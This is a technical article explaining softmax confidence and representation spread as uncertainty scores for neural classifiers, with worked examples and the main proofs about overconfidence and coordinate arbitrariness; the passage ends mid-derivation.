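# Spread of representations and softmax confidence as measures of uncertainty

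## What the two scores measure

Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that studies how far a user can rely on a single prediction of a trained model. A neural network returns an answer for every input, including inputs its training did not prepare it for, and a good average accuracy does not show which answers are wrong. A hospital that sorts scans with such a network may want to accept the clear cases automatically and pass the rest to a radiologist. To do that, it needs a score for each scan that it can use to separate the two groups.

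Softmax confidence, the standard score, comes from the last step of the network's computation. Representation spread comes from an earlier step and requires several versions of that step's result for the same input.

### From a picture to a softmax confidence

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Google PAIR's 2023 interactive explainer *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* uses the ten handwritten digits as its classes. The classifier is a neural network that receives the picture as a grid of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums.

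All the layers before the last one form the encoder. It turns a picture into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called the picture's representation, or embedding. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, write the representation of an input $x$ as $\phi(x)$. In ViT-B/16, a common image network, it has 768 entries. Training gathers pictures of one class into the same region of this 768-dimensional space, because the last layer can only separate classes with flat boundaries. Some encoders are instead trained without class labels, which is called self-supervised training. These come without a last layer, and users add one for their own task.

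The last layer, or head, computes one raw score per class, the logit:

$$z = W\phi(x) + b$$

Each row of $W$ holds the weights for one class, and $b$ holds one constant per class. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 0, the exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01 after rounding. Only the differences between logits affect the outputs, so logits of 105, 102 and 100 would give the same values.

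Softmax confidence is the largest of these outputs, $\max_i p_i$, so 0.95 in the example. It can never fall below $1/K$. The other common score is the entropy of the whole output distribution,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i,$$

which is zero when one class takes everything and reaches $\log K$ when all classes are equal. The example has an entropy of 0.23 (with natural logarithms), against a ceiling of 1.10 for three classes. Entropy also registers how the remainder divides. Outputs of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have the same maximum as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, use "softmax confidence" for either score. Here it means the maximum alone.

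Softmax outputs must sum to 1, so they can't all be high at once. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs. A photograph of a cat and a dog together might produce 0.5 and 0.5, even if the features of both are clear, because the two outputs can't both be 0.9. A photograph of a cactus might produce 0.15 and 0.85. Similarly, Google PAIR's digit classifier can label a shoe as a "2" with 100% confidence. The softmax formula doesn't reserve any of the total for inputs that belong to no class, though in practice softmax confidence is still a workable baseline for detecting them.

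### Representation spread

Spread is a distance between vectors that all stand for the same input. Call them $h_1, \dots, h_M$. Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, take the largest cosine distance between any two of them:

$$S(x) = \max_{i<j}\left(1 - \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so cosine distance does not depend on their lengths. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. Nguyen and colleagues reason that there is less uncertainty if all the versions land on one point than if they land in wildly different places. This intuition concerns the stability of the encoder, and only experiments can show whether an unstable representation goes with a wrong answer.

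A maximum depends on the single most distant pair, and adding further vectors can only raise it, so values are comparable only at the same $M$. The variance uses every pair. Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, write it as

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i<j}\|h_i - h_j\|^2 .$$

This version uses ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, so the lengths of the vectors count unless one first rescales them all to length one.

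Both formulas leave open where the several vectors come from. A source is whatever yields one of them, and there are six main kinds:

- Separately trained encoders differ in the training run; Park and colleagues, for instance, train ten from different random starting points for each method and dataset.
- Dropout passes differ in which units of the network are active, because dropout switches off a fresh random subset each time the picture goes through.
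- Weight perturbations differ in the random noise that somebody adds to the weights of a single encoder.
- Altered copies differ in the input itself, which is cropped, rotated or brightened while the network stays fixed.
- Layers differ in depth, since one pass through a network produces a vector at every stage.
- Sampled answers differ in their wording, because a language model picks its words partly at random, and an encoder then turns each answer into a vector.

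Spread measures different things depending on where the representations come from. Spread across encoders reflects how much the representation depends on chance variation in training. Spread across altered copies of an input reflects how sensitive one encoder is to changes such as cropping or rotation, and it may be large merely because the crop removed the object from the image. Some spread across layers is expected, because layers are meant to change the representation. A finding about one kind of spread may not apply to another.

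A small example shows how little softmax confidence and spread constrain each other. Suppose three sources give vectors of length one, in a plane, at 0, 5 and 10 degrees. The widest angle is 10 degrees, its cosine is 0.985, and the spread is 0.015. If the vectors are instead at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the widest angle is 120 degrees, its cosine is −0.5, and the spread is 1.5. The variance rises from 0.005 to 0.56. Now suppose a two-class classifier takes the vector at 0 degrees, which is in both sets, as its input, and its two logits differ by 2.94. Softmax confidence is 0.95 in both cases because the classifier doesn't use the other two vectors.

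One can also pass those vectors through the head. If the gap between the logits shrinks with the cosine of the angle, all three vectors in the narrow set give the first class a probability of 0.95. The wide set gives it 0.95, 0.81 and 0.19, so the third source favours the other class. But if the three vectors come from separately trained encoders, each with its own head turned through the same angle as its vector, then every head outputs 0.95 for the same class while the spread remains 1.5. Vectors from separate encoders therefore need aligning before anyone compares them. Park and colleagues compare neighbours instead of coordinates. Their neighbourhood consistency is the overlap between the sets of reference examples nearest to the input in the different representation spaces.

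### Two quantities that resemble spread

Distance to training data also works with representations and distances, but it uses one encoder and many examples. It compares a single representation of the new input with the representations of training pictures. The plainest version, which Park and colleagues use as a point of comparison, averages the distances to the $k$ nearest of those pictures. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe the widespread Mahalanobis version. It summarises each class $c$ by its mean representation $\mu_c$, and the training data's covariance matrix $\Sigma$ sets the scale:

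$$d(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

A deviation counts for less in directions where the training data vary a lot. Shin and Kim also restrict the comparison to training pictures of the class the classifier predicted.

All these versions assume that unfamiliar inputs end up far from familiar ones. Spread doesn't rely on this assumption. Every dropout pass might send an unfamiliar picture to the same point far from all training examples, so that its spread would be zero. The passes might also scatter a picture whose average position is in the middle of a training cluster.

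Prediction disagreement comes after the head. It takes several output distributions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for one input and measures how much they differ. The usual measure is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model, which for $M$ equally weighted members is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average of the separate entropies:

$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

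If two classifiers both output 0.5 and 0.5 for two classes, the entropy of their average output equals the average of their separate entropies, so the mutual information is zero. If one outputs 1 and 0 and the other 0 and 1, the average is again 0.5 and 0.5, so a user who saw only the average could not tell the two cases apart. But each separate entropy is now zero, so the mutual information is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

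The encoders with matching heads had a large spread but no disagreement. Two output distributions can also differ slightly when the cosine spread is zero. If a second pass doubles the length of the vector at 0 degrees and keeps its direction, the gap between the logits doubles and the output rises from 0.95 to 0.997.

| Score | Computed from | Needed at test time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | One output distribution | One pass through encoder and head | $1/K$ to 1 |
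| Representation spread | Several representations of one input | Several sources; no head and no training examples | 0 to 2 (largest cosine distance) |
| Distance to training data | One representation of the input and those of many training examples | One pass, plus stored training representations or a summary of them | 0 upwards, without a ceiling (Mahalanobis) |
| Prediction disagreement | Several output distributions for one input | Several sources, each with a head | 0 to $\log K$ (mutual information) |

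Softmax confidence falls as uncertainty grows and the other three rise, so anyone comparing them has to flip a sign first. They also differ in how much computation they need. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) counts one forward pass per prediction for methods that use a single fixed network. Methods that use dropout, several networks or altered copies need several passes, and a collection of separately trained networks also needs more training and memory. Much of this computation is the same for spread and for disagreement. Someone who runs thirty dropout passes to average the outputs already has the intermediate vectors and needs only to compute the distances between them.

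### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it. Pearce and colleagues illustrate both with a digit classifier. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 should produce aleatoric uncertainty, since careful readers would also disagree about it. A picture of a shirt should produce epistemic uncertainty, since nothing in the classifier's training is relevant to shirts.

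The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. Fakour and colleagues reproduce an example in which two classes overlap with one feature but separate cleanly with two. Adding the second feature lowers the aleatoric uncertainty but raises the epistemic uncertainty, because the same training points leave more of the larger space empty.

The most popular way to quantify aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately is the formula for mutual information. Its first term represents total uncertainty, the second represents aleatoric uncertainty, and their difference, the mutual information, represents epistemic uncertainty. The two-classifier example fits this reading well. If both classifiers output 0.5, this suggests that the picture is ambiguous, while confident but opposite outputs suggest that training didn't settle the answer. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic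 Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) objects to these labels. People use "epistemic" to mean the amount by which uncertainty would shrink with unlimited further data, but with a finite training set the mutual information only estimates that amount, and the estimate can be far off. The paper attributes the problem to using two terms for more than two quantities.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that variation between dropout representations could measure epistemic uncertainty. This is reasonable when the sources of the representations differ in something that more training data would determine, such as the weights. It is less reasonable when the sources are altered copies of an input, because a blurred or half-hidden object can produce spread for aleatoric reasons. A single softmax output cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, since a handwriting classifier may assign 0.5 to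 each of two classes for either an ambiguous scrawl or a picture of a shirt.

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift that make an input out-of-distribution. In covariate shift, the picture changes but its correct label is still among the classifier's labels, so the classifier can still be right. An example is a cartoon of a cat given to a classifier trained on photographs. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that is not among the labels, such as an aeroplane given to a classifier of cats and dogs, so any label the classifier chooses is wrong.

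### Two tests, and what a good result means in each

Most experiments on these scores report an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases flagged against the share of negative cases flagged as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the cases, not on the score's scale.

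The evaluation then depends on which inputs count as positive. Out-of-distribution detection treats unfamiliar inputs as positive, while failure detection treats the inputs that the classifier gets wrong as positive. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, explain the difference with a classifier that tells apes from bears. An ape of a kind missing from the training data is unfamiliar, but the classifier may still correctly output "ape". It may also label a bear from the training distribution an ape. A meerkat is unfamiliar, and the classifier is certain to get it wrong.

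The same score can get very different results on the two tests, as an example with four pictures shows. Two pictures show familiar bears, one classified correctly and one wrongly. The other two show unfamiliar animals, an ape classified correctly and a meerkat. If a score ranks the ape as most uncertain, followed by the meerkat, the wrongly classified bear and the correctly classified bear, both unfamiliar pictures rank above both familiar ones, so the AUROC for out-of-distribution detection is 1. For failure detection, the positives are the meerkat and the wrongly classified bear. Both rank above the correctly classified bear but below the ape, so two of the four pairs are ordered correctly and the AUROC is 0.5. If the score instead ranks the wrongly classified bear first, followed by the meerkat, the ape and the correctly classified bear, the AUROC is 0.5 for out-of-distribution detection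 and 1 for failure detection.

Softmax confidence concerns doubt about which label on the list is correct. Li and colleagues also argue that this differs from doubt about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. An ambiguous but ordinary picture raises plenty of doubt about the label and none about whether it belongs to the distribution. The reverse is true of a picture of an aeroplane that happens to share the features a network uses to tell cats from dogs.

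Jaeger and colleagues argue that work on out-of-distribution detection usually states the aim of catching a classifier's mistakes but then tests for something else. They add that "unfamiliar" has no sharp definition when the shift is gradual, whereas a classification error does. The objection seems right wherever a classifier has a definite task, but it has less force for a self-supervised encoder that has no task yet and so makes no mistakes to catch. In failure detection, the classifier's errors define the positives, so a method that alters the classifier, for instance by adding dropout in training, also alters the test used to evaluate it. A method that made the classifier worse could therefore get a misleadingly high AUROC if the added errors were easy to detect.

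Neither test measures calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 95% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.95 are correct. A classifier can be calibrated without ranking its predictions well, and the reverse is also possible. A classifier with 90% accuracy that gave every prediction a confidence of 0.9 would be calibrated overall but have an AUROC of 0.5 for failure detection. Halving every confidence in a well-ranked list would leave the AUROC unchanged but ruin the calibration. Spread values such as 0.015 and 1.5 are distances, not probabilities, so calibration doesn't apply to them until they are converted into a chance of error. That conversion requires measuring how often the classifier fails at each level of spread on inputs with known answers.

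## Proofs about softmax confidence

Most proven results about softmax confidence concern inputs far from the training data. The proofs rely on two elementary properties of the softmax function.

### Shifting and scaling the logits

Softmax outputs depend only on the differences between logits, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies each exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Logits of (2, 1, 0) and (102, 101, 100) both give the top class a softmax output of 0.665, so the overall level of the logits is lost. If a strange picture produced low logits for every class, a user might want to read that as "none of these", but the softmax outputs would not show it. Energy-based scores, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) includes among its comparisons, keep the level by taking the logarithm of the summed exponentials. This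 gives 2.41 for the first set of logits and 102.41 for the second.

Multiplying every logit by a number above one does change the outputs. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $\exp(z_k)$ shows why:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k}\exp(-(z_k-z_j))}$$

If $k$ is the top class, every gap $z_k - z_j$ with $j \neq k$ is positive. Multiplying the logits by a constant greater than 1 widens these gaps, so the exponentials $e^{-(z_k - z_j)}$ shrink and $p_k$ rises. For example, multiplying the logits (2, 1, 0) by five gives (10, 5, 0), which raises the top output from 0.665 to 0.993 without changing the order of the classes. As the multiplier grows, the top output approaches 1, unless two classes tie for the top, when each approaches 0.5. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, uses the same property to lower the confidence by dividing all logits by a constant greater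 than 1.

### Scaling an input without limit

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up an input eventually has the same effect as scaling up the logits. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network reduces to one linear formula, $z = Vx + a$. The inputs that share a pattern fill a region with flat sides. The network has finitely many units, so there are finitely many such regions. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

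Now multiply every pixel of a picture $x$ by a number $\alpha$ and let $\alpha$ grow. The scaled inputs move outwards along a straight line. The line can't leave a region and come back to it, because of convexity, and it can't enter new regions for ever, because there are only finitely many. So beyond some value of $\alpha$ it stays in a single region, where the gap between two logits is

$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j),$$

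with $v_k$ the row of $V$ for class $k$. The constants $a_k$ and $a_j$ stay fixed while the other term grows in proportion to $\alpha$. If one class has the largest value of $v_k \cdot x$, its gap over every other class grows without bound, and its softmax output tends to 1.

The theorem describes only the limit, so confidence can fall and the predicted class can change as $\alpha$ grows. Suppose that a two-class network is already in its last region at $\alpha = 1$, and that the logit of class A minus that of class B is $0.5\alpha - 2$. At $\alpha = 1$ the network predicts class B with a confidence of 0.82. Confidence falls to 0.5 at $\alpha = 4$, where the classes are tied, and then rises to 0.9997 for class A at $\alpha = 20$.

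The proof requires that no two rows of $V$ are identical, since two classes with identical rows would keep a constant gap between their logits. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, which seems fair. The proof also requires that the direction of $x$ doesn't produce an exact tie, which excludes almost no inputs. The restriction on architecture matters more. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, and average or max pooling. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and layer normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the input. Neither operation is piecewise linear, so the theorem doesn't cover transformers such as ViT-B/16.

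Temperature scaling doesn't help, because a gap that grows without bound still does so after division by a constant. Hein and colleagues conclude that no method working on the classifier's output can identify these inputs, and that only a change of architecture removes the problem. This is right for the softmax outputs, but the logits become enormous, and a rule that flagged abnormally large gaps could catch them. The logits are $W\phi(x) + b$ with fixed $W$ and $b$, so $\phi(x)$ must also grow without bound. Its distance to the training data therefore grows without bound on the same inputs for which softmax confidence tends to 1.

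Overconfidence far from the training data comes from applying a softmax to logits that grow linearly, not from the softmax alone. In a radial basis function network, each logit is instead a weighted sum of terms $\exp(-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2)$, one for each training example $x_l$. Far from all the examples, every term is nearly zero, so the logits are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues prove that every softmax output comes within any chosen margin of $1/K$ far enough from the examples, and they give a formula for the distance required.

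### Single features and several networks

Ulmer and Cinà, in *Know Your Limits* (2021), let one feature of the input grow while the others stay fixed. This suits hospital records better than pictures, because a laboratory value entered in the wrong unit can be a thousand times too large in an otherwise normal record.

Their main theorem covers four scores:

- softmax confidence;
- the variance of the class probabilities across several networks;
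- the entropy of the averaged output;
- the mutual information.

The result applies to ReLU networks, whether used singly, in ensembles of separately trained networks, with repeated dropout passes, or with variational inference, which learns a distribution over weights and samples networks from it. As the chosen feature grows, each score settles at a fixed value. The reasoning extends that of Hein and colleagues. Each network divides the input space into its own regions, and the growing input eventually stays in one region of each network. Every network's output settles there, so the scores computed from those outputs settle too.

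Ulmer and Cinà state the result in terms of gradients, so that far enough out a small change to *any* feature leaves the score almost unchanged. They assume that the matrix $V$ of each last region contains no zeros, but this is not enough. If two classes have logits $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 2x_2$, the matrix has no zeros, but the gap between the logits is $x_2$ however large $x_1$ becomes, so the output still depends on $x_2$. The gradient result does hold if the growing feature has a different weight in $V$ for each class. Ulmer and Cinà add this assumption only later, to show that a single network's confidence tends to 1. The simpler claim that scores settle as one feature grows needs neither assumption, because in the last region every gap either grows without bound or stays constant.

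An uncertainty score that stops rising with distance can still be high. If two networks both become certain about an extreme input, the mutual information tends to 0 when they choose the same class and to its two-class maximum when they choose different classes. In the second case, the ensemble flags the input as strongly as it can. Ulmer and Cinà's theorem supports the claim that the scores stop rising with distance, which is weaker than their conclusion that these methods can't detect out-of-distribution inputs reliably. Whether the scores level off at a useful value depends on how much the networks disagree, which the paper leaves open.

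Ulmer and Cinà's illustrations are consistent with the proofs. They trained classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points in a plane and mapped each score over the surrounding area. A single network, dropout scored by mutual information, and an ordinary ensemble scored by class variance all had large open-ended areas of constant confidence. The effect was weaker in an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ. They leave open whether the results extend to categorical features, which can't grow without limit, and to GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models.

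### What the entropy of one network can miss

Mukhoti and colleagues argue, without relying on distance, that the softmax entropy of a single fixed network is an unreliable guide to epistemic uncertainty. They derive this from the behaviour of ensembles, starting from the fact that the entropy of an ensemble's average output equals the mutual information plus the average entropy of the members' outputs.

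An ensemble of two networks that sort pictures into two classes could give the same average output for two very different pictures. For an unfamiliar picture, one network outputs 0.9 and 0.1 and the other outputs 0.1 and 0.9. For an ambiguous but familiar picture, both output 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 0.5 and 0.5 for both pictures, with an entropy of 0.69 nats.

| | Entropy of the average output | Entropy of each network | Mutual information |
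|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar picture | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Ambiguous picture | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The ensemble's mutual information is higher for the unfamiliar picture than for the familiar one. Either network alone gives a lower entropy for the unfamiliar picture, so using just one network would rank the two pictures in the wrong order.

The general result concerns two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose average outputs have entropies within $\epsilon$ of each other. If the mutual information of $x_1$ exceeds that of $x_2$ by more than $\delta$, then at least one network in the ensemble has a softmax entropy that is lower for $x_1$ than for $x_2$ by more than $\delta - \epsilon$. This follows because the entropy of the average output is the sum of the mutual information and the networks' average entropy. The average entropy is therefore lower for $x_1$ by more than $\delta - \epsilon$,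 and at least one network must show a difference at least as large as the average. With two classes, lower entropy always means higher softmax confidence, so that network is also more confident on $x_1$.

A reversal follows only if $\delta$ is at least as large as $\epsilon$, so the two inputs must have similar total entropy. No reversal occurs, for example, when the familiar picture is clear and both networks output 0.99 and 0.01 for it. Each network's entropy is 0.06 for this picture and 0.33 for the unfamiliar one, so both networks rank them correctly. Mukhoti and colleagues accept that entropy can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs well in curated datasets, which contain few ambiguous examples. The argument is strongest where ambiguous inputs are common, as in medical scans on which experts disagree.

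The proof also guarantees only that some networks reverse the order. That may be one network in five, and a user with a single network can't tell whether it is one of them. Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate this with five networks trained on one-dimensional data with a gap in the middle. Softmax entropy was consistently high at ambiguous points, but inside the gap, where there was no training data, it was high for some networks and low for others.

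The assumption most open to dispute is that mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty correctly. Mukhoti and colleagues support it with experience from areas such as active learning, where a score selects the examples people should label next, and they note that not every architecture will behave as their argument describes. Bickford Smith and co-authors' objection applies here, since with finite training data the mutual information is only an estimate, and possibly a poor one. If all members of an ensemble make the same confident mistake, the mutual information is zero, and the proof gives no reason to distrust any of them. So the argument establishes that the entropy of one network can't reproduce the ensemble's ranking in every case, but not that softmax entropy carries no information about epistemic uncertainty. The failure to reproduce the ranking matters to the extent that the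 ranking is right.

Mukhoti and colleagues respond by using two separate scores. They keep softmax entropy as the measure of ambiguity. To measure unfamiliarity, they fit a Gaussian distribution to the training representations of each class and compute the density of the fitted distributions at the new representation. This score is related to the Mahalanobis distance. The fitted Gaussians also yield class probabilities that could replace the softmax, but Mukhoti and colleagues prove that a mixture with one Gaussian per class can't in general be both the best description of where the representations lie and the best-calibrated classifier. When the classes overlap, the two aims require different Gaussians. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, also uses density for epistemic uncertainty and softmax entropy for aleatoric uncertainty.

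### Extreme inputs and ordinary pictures

The theorems about scaling assume that inputs can grow without bound, but pixel values usually run from 0 to 1. A picture with one fully white pixel can't be scaled up without leaving that range. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Within a bounded range, the gaps between logits have a maximum, so confidence can't come arbitrarily close to 1, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also notes. The maximum confidence might still be very high, such as 0.9999.

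To see how much scaling is necessary in practice, Hein and colleagues generated images of uniform random noise and searched for the smallest scaling factor that gave 99.9% confidence. They then returned the scaled images to the valid range by setting every value above 1 to 1, and counted how many still had a confidence above 95%. They tested ordinary networks and networks trained with their remedy, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET). ACET trains a network to give all classes equal probability on noise images and on the most confidently classified variations near them. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes).

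| Training data | Median factor, ordinary | Above 95% in valid range, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Above 95% in valid range, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 9.9 | 0.0% |

A finite factor was always enough, as the theorem predicts, even after training designed to prevent this. ACET raised the factor on three of the four datasets but did not change the median on CIFAR-100. The results for images with valid pixel values go beyond the theorem, because they show that ordinary networks can be highly confident about such images even when they are meaningless.

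These figures are still not failure rates for the pictures a classifier is likely to be given. The search picked each factor because it produced high confidence, and the resulting images are unusual. At the median factor for SVHN, about 96% of the values in a noise image reach the maximum, leaving an almost blank white picture with a few darker specks. A photograph of an unfamiliar object has much the same range of brightness as the training pictures, and Pearce and co-authors offer an explanation for why softmax confidence often falls on such inputs. For a picture of a shirt given to a digit classifier, the scaling theorems allow any confidence from $1/K$ to just below 1.

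## Proofs about the spread of representations

Representation spread doesn't pass through a softmax, so the theorems in which confidence tends to 1 don't apply to it, but it has other weaknesses. Its value depends on the lengths of the vectors, which may differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When the vectors come from separately trained encoders, it also depends on the coordinates each encoder uses. The proposed repairs also have proofs, but some require assumptions that ordinary classifiers violate.

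### Length and angle

The sum over pairs that defines the variance can also be written as an average over single vectors:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i<j}\|h_i-h_j\|^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|h_i-\bar h\|^2$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average of the vectors, so the variance is their mean squared distance from $\bar h$. For two vectors, it equals a quarter of the squared distance between them.

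Nguyen and colleagues expand each squared distance into the lengths of the two vectors and the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\|u-v\|^2 = \|u\|^2+\|v\|^2-2\|u\|\|v\|\cos\theta$$

Rearranging the right-hand side separates the effect of length from that of angle:

$$\|u-v\|^2 = (\|u\|-\|v\|)^2 + 2\|u\|\|v\|(1-\cos\theta)$$

The term in the last bracket is the cosine distance. The formula multiplies it by the lengths of both vectors, so the same angle adds 25 times as much to the squared distance between vectors of length 10 as between vectors of length 2. Euclidean and cosine distance can therefore rank the same pairs in opposite orders:

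| Lengths | Angle | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10° | 1.74 | 0.015 |
| 2 and 2 | 30° | 1.04 | 0.134 |
| 10 and 12 | 0° | 2.00 | 0 |

This matters because vector length may depend on how familiar the input is. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar picture lacks the features a network responds to, so fewer units may activate and the vectors may be shorter. Euclidean spread would then be lower for unfamiliar inputs, the reverse of what a user wants, and they found this reversal in dropout experiments on a digit classifier. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Representation Reliability in Self-Supervised Learning Models*, suspect a similar effect across separately trained encoders. Longer vectors tend to be more reliable, so reliable inputs would lie in the outer part of the space, where distances are larger.

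Cosine distance removes the effect of length. Rescaling every vector to length one before taking Euclidean distances also removes it, because the squared distance between two such vectors is twice their cosine distance. The variance of the rescaled vectors is $1-\|\bar h\|^2$, where $\bar h$ is their mean, so it ranges from 0, when the vectors are identical, to 1, when they sum to zero. Both methods discard length, which may itself be a useful score. But a user can measure length in a single pass, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that repeated passes are worth the extra computation only if they provide something else.

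They also prove that scores computed from softmax outputs can't replace angular spread. Adding a constant to every logit can rotate the logit vector by a right angle, from (1, 0) to (0, −1), without changing the softmax outputs. Scaling the logits changes the outputs but not the angle. So cosine spread at the last layer contains information that the mutual information between prediction and model doesn't.

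Some of that extra information may be meaningless, though, because an angle depends on where the zero point is. For example, the representations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine distance of 1. Adding 10 to every entry gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have a cosine distance of only 0.005. A head can cancel the added constant by changing its own constants $b$, so the predictions stay the same. All inputs to one network share a zero point, so their cosine spreads are comparable in that respect, but a cosine spread of 0.1 may mean different things in different networks.

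### Arbitrary coordinates

Cosine distance doesn't help when each encoder has its own coordinate system. Park and colleagues study this problem for self-supervised encoders. They define the reliability of an input's representation as how well the heads that users later add perform on that input, averaged over the users' tasks. Their Theorem 1 shows that the variance across encoders can't be used in general to estimate reliability, even though disagreement between classifiers is a common sign of uncertainty. For any input and any constant $A$, there exist encoders whose representations of the input have a variance of at least $A$, but the best heads for those encoders make identical predictions on every task.

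Two encoders can represent the same input differently and still lead to the same prediction. Suppose encoder A represents an input as (1, 0), and its head multiplies each coordinate by 3. The logits are (3, 0), so softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.95. Encoder B rotates all of A's vectors by 90 degrees, so it represents the same input as (0, 1). B's head uses 3 times the second coordinate as its first logit and −3 times the first coordinate as its second. The logits are again (3, 0), and the first class again has a probability of 0.95. The squared distance between the two representations is 2, so their variance is 0.5, and their cosine distance is 1. If both encoders multiplied their outputs by 100 and both heads divided their weights by 100, the variance would be 5,000 and the predictions would not change.

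The general proof follows the same steps. Let $R$ be an invertible linear map that turns B's representations into A's, and let $g$ be the best head for A. Then the best head for B applies $R$ and then $g$. If another head did better on B, we could convert A's representations into B's with $R^{-1}$, attach that head, and beat $g$ on A, which contradicts the choice of $g$. The argument requires that a head combined with a linear map is still an allowed head. This holds for linear heads and for neural networks that begin with an unrestricted linear layer.

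The variance can grow without limit only if the representations can. In the rigorous version of the theorem, $A$ must stay below the square of half the diameter of the space. Vectors of length one lie on a sphere of diameter 2, so $A$ can be anything below 1, which is almost the whole range. Rescaling the representations to length one therefore doesn't fix the score. The usual penalty on large weights when training a head doesn't fix it either, because a rotation leaves the size of the weights unchanged. Stretching changes their size, and the heads may then differ slightly.

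Low variance is no more trustworthy than high variance. Park and colleagues describe a picture of a fox that one encoder places near a dog and far from a cat, while another encoder does the opposite. If the first encoder represents dogs near (1, 0) and cats near (0, 1), the second swaps the two, and both represent the fox as (1, 0), then the variance of the fox's representation is zero, even though the first encoder's head answers "dog" and the second's answers "cat".

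Theorem 1 is about encoders that could exist, so training might in principle still produce encoders with similar coordinates. Research on identifiability, which asks how far a model's outputs determine its internal parts, gives little reason to expect this. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that, under a condition on the diversity of the data, a broad family of models is identifiable only up to a linear transformation. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) restates the result for two models with equal likelihoods. In models of this family, the probability of an output $y$ depends on the product $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ of a vector for the input and a vector for the output. A softmax classifier without the constants $b$ has this form, with the rows of $W$ as the output vectors.

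The derivation is short. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of $y_i$ and a fixed output $y_0$ is $f(x)\cdot(g(y_i)-g(y_0))$. If two models give equal probabilities everywhere, these products must be equal too. Let the representations have $d$ entries, and collect $d$ of the differences $g(y_i)-g(y_0)$ as the columns of a matrix $L$, with $L'$ for the other model. Then

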